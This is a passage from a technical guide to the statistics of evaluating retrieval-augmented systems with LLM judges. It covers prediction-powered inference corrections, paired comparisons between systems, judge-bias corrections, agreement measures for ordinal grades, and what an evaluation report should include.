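Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) soon applied PPI to retrieval-augmented systems in *ARES*. They used questions and answers generated by another language model to train small models to judge whether passages were relevant and whether answers were faithful and relevant. ARES then corrects the judges' pass rates with about 150 or more human-labelled examples and reports a 95% interval for each system. They report that ARES needed 78% fewer human annotations than scoring by annotation alone.

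ARES was tested on nine artificial systems, made by mixing known good and bad examples so that their true success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. It ranks systems by the midpoints of their confidence intervals, which hides any overlap between the intervals. At a success rate of 80%, an estimate from 150 human labels alone has a margin of error of 6.4 points, so even considerably narrower intervals would often overlap for neighbouring systems.

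Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the method to precision at k, where the judge labels individual passages but the score is calculated for each question. With 30 human-labelled queries from a shopping search benchmark, the standard error of precision@4 was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries by hand would have. The judge's labels cost $946. Divekar also found that labelling 3,000 queries with the judge, which would have cost about $47, worked almost as well as labelling 60,000.

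At Amazon, the method ranked three versions of a search system using 100 labels that experts produced in two hours and 8,400 judge labels. A live test confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison of three versions, and a random guess would pick the best one a third of the time.

For a 0-to-5 scale, an evaluator can also correct each grade separately. Chen and colleagues' most general method calculates the average human score for each grade the judge gives. If people give an average of 4.3 to answers that the judge graded 5, each of those answers counts as 4.3. In simulations, this method produced narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship between the human and judge scores wasn't linear.

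Lee and colleagues correct the whole distribution of grades in a similar way. They simulated 1,000 items with six ordered grades and a judge that favoured the middle grades, then used 200 labelled items to estimate how often the judge confused each grade with each of the others. The true share of items in the top two grades was 25%, the judge's grades gave 20%, and the correction brought the estimate back to 25%. The mean barely needed correcting, since the true mean and the judge's mean were both 3.55. The judge's errors at the two ends of the scale cancelled out in the mean but not in the share above a threshold. Six grades require estimates of 30 separate error rates, so rare grades need extra human labels or must be merged with neighbouring grades.

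Other recent methods correct single grades or whole rankings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a small human sample to fit an ordinal model that predicts people's grades from the judge's. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts an interval around each grade and proposes its midpoint as a better estimate of the human grade. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) calculates a range of possible ranks for each system, such as second to fourth, and can certify that a system is among the best k. It also corrects for people comparing some pairs of systems more often than others, by giving more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be chosen.

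### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Questions differ in difficulty, and both systems usually do worse on the hard ones. Subtracting the two grades for each question removes most of that variation. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions with mean grades of 3.6 and 3.4, and both sets of grades have a standard deviation of 1.2. If an evaluator treats the two sets as unrelated, the difference of 0.2 has a margin of error of 0.33 and could easily be due to chance. If the two sets have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.93, and the margin falls to 0.18. The interval is then 0.02 to 0.38, so A is probably better.

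The bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two systems on any metric. For a test set of 100 questions, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the systems' scores on that draw. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each draw has to keep both systems' grades for a question together to preserve the advantage of pairing.

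Bal and Puhan tested all their strategies on the same 250 questions but published a separate interval for each strategy. The precision intervals for re-ranking (0.818 to 0.885) and vector search (0.766 to 0.846) overlap. If the two sets of scores were independent, the difference of 0.043 would have a margin of error of about 0.052 and would not be significant. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because the re-ranker selects from the vector search's candidates, the margin would be about 0.037 and the difference would be significant. Determining whether it is significant requires the scores for each question.

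For ordinal grades, an evaluator can count which system got the higher grade on each question. If A is ahead on 30 questions, B is ahead on 15 and they tie on the other 55, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time between equally good systems. This method requires no assumption about the spacing between grades, but it counts a lead of one grade the same as a lead of four.

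Pairing doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one system. Correcting for it requires people to grade both systems' answers to a sample of the questions. If the judge puts A ahead by 0.4 overall, but A's lead on the sample is 0.25 smaller in the human grades than in the judge's, the corrected lead is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.

A PPI correction computed from one system's labeled answers can be reused for another system. If the judge has the same error rates on both, this preserves their order but shrinks the gap between them. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, a true gap of 10 points is estimated as 6.5. The Rogan–Gladen correction restores the full gap, but only if the error rates are the same.

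In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
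| Rogan–Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, yet the result still looked statistically certain. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. The cause is that Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers more accurately than Gemma's. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

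Fiedler recommends calculating J for each system before trusting any correction, but passing this check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the values of J were similar enough to pass, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The safest design is to use PPI++ with a separate human-graded sample for each system.

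### Measuring agreement on ordered grades

The human sample also shows how well the judge agrees with people, but the result depends on the measure. Suppose people give six answers the grades 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge X gives them 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and Judge Y gives them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. Both match people on four answers, but X misses the other two by one grade and Y by five.

| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y |
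|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.93 | −0.43 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval version | 0.93 | −0.31 |
| ICC | 0.94 | −0.56 |

Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement by the number of grades between the two raters, and quadratic weighted kappa penalizes it by the square of that number. A published weighted kappa means little unless it is reported with the type of weighting, since the same judge got 0.81 with one type and 0.93 with the other.

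Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled grades. It works with any number of raters and with missing grades, so it suits a project where several people each graded part of the sample. Its ordinal version bases the distance between two grades on how many observed grades lie between them, so it doesn't assume the grades are equally spaced. Quadratic kappa, interval alpha and the ICC all use squared distances and usually give similar results on larger samples.

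Weighted kappa is the natural choice for one judge and one person giving whole grades. The ICC suits fractional grades and averages over several raters, which is how Li and colleagues used it. All of these measures fall when the answers are similar in quality, and none shows whether the judge grades too high or too low. Judge X gets 0.93 or more on three of these measures but never gives a 0 or a 5. A half-page table of human grades against judge grades, with six grades on each side, makes such patterns easy to see.

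### What to report

Bal and Puhan's list of settings is a good example. It gives the dated version of GPT-4o mini, its temperature as generator and as judge, the embedding model, the passage length and overlap, the value of k and the random seed. The paper also gives the DeepEval version and states that the same model wrote and judged the answers. Fiedler's checklist covers the statistics that such lists tend to omit. The two lists and the problems described above suggest reporting at least the following.

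| Part of the evaluation | What another evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Test set | the questions and reference answers, or how many there were and where they came from |
| Retrieval | passage length, overlap, k, and the formula for precision |
| Judge | exact model version, full prompt with anchors, temperature, number of runs |
| Grades | the distribution, the mean, and how many grades were missing |
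| Human sample | its size, how the evaluator chose it, how many people graded each answer |
| Correction | the method, the judge's sensitivity and specificity or average error, and whether systems shared a sample |
| Uncertainty | the interval, and whether it covers the choice of questions, the human sample and repeated runs |
| Comparison | the difference between systems with its own interval, calculated question by question |

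Two sentences are enough to report the main result of the earlier example: "The mean grade was 3.8 out of 5 (95% interval 3.6 to 4.0), corrected by PPI from a judge mean of 4.1 on 1,000 answers. The correction used human grades for 100 other answers, chosen at random."

Even with a complete description, others may not be able to repeat an evaluation exactly, because companies withdraw models. Before Sunkavalli's study of essay grading was finished, one provider classed a judge model as legacy and restricted access to it. Publishing the answers, the retrieved passages and every individual grade lets others recalculate the results without the original judge, or grade the same answers with a new one.
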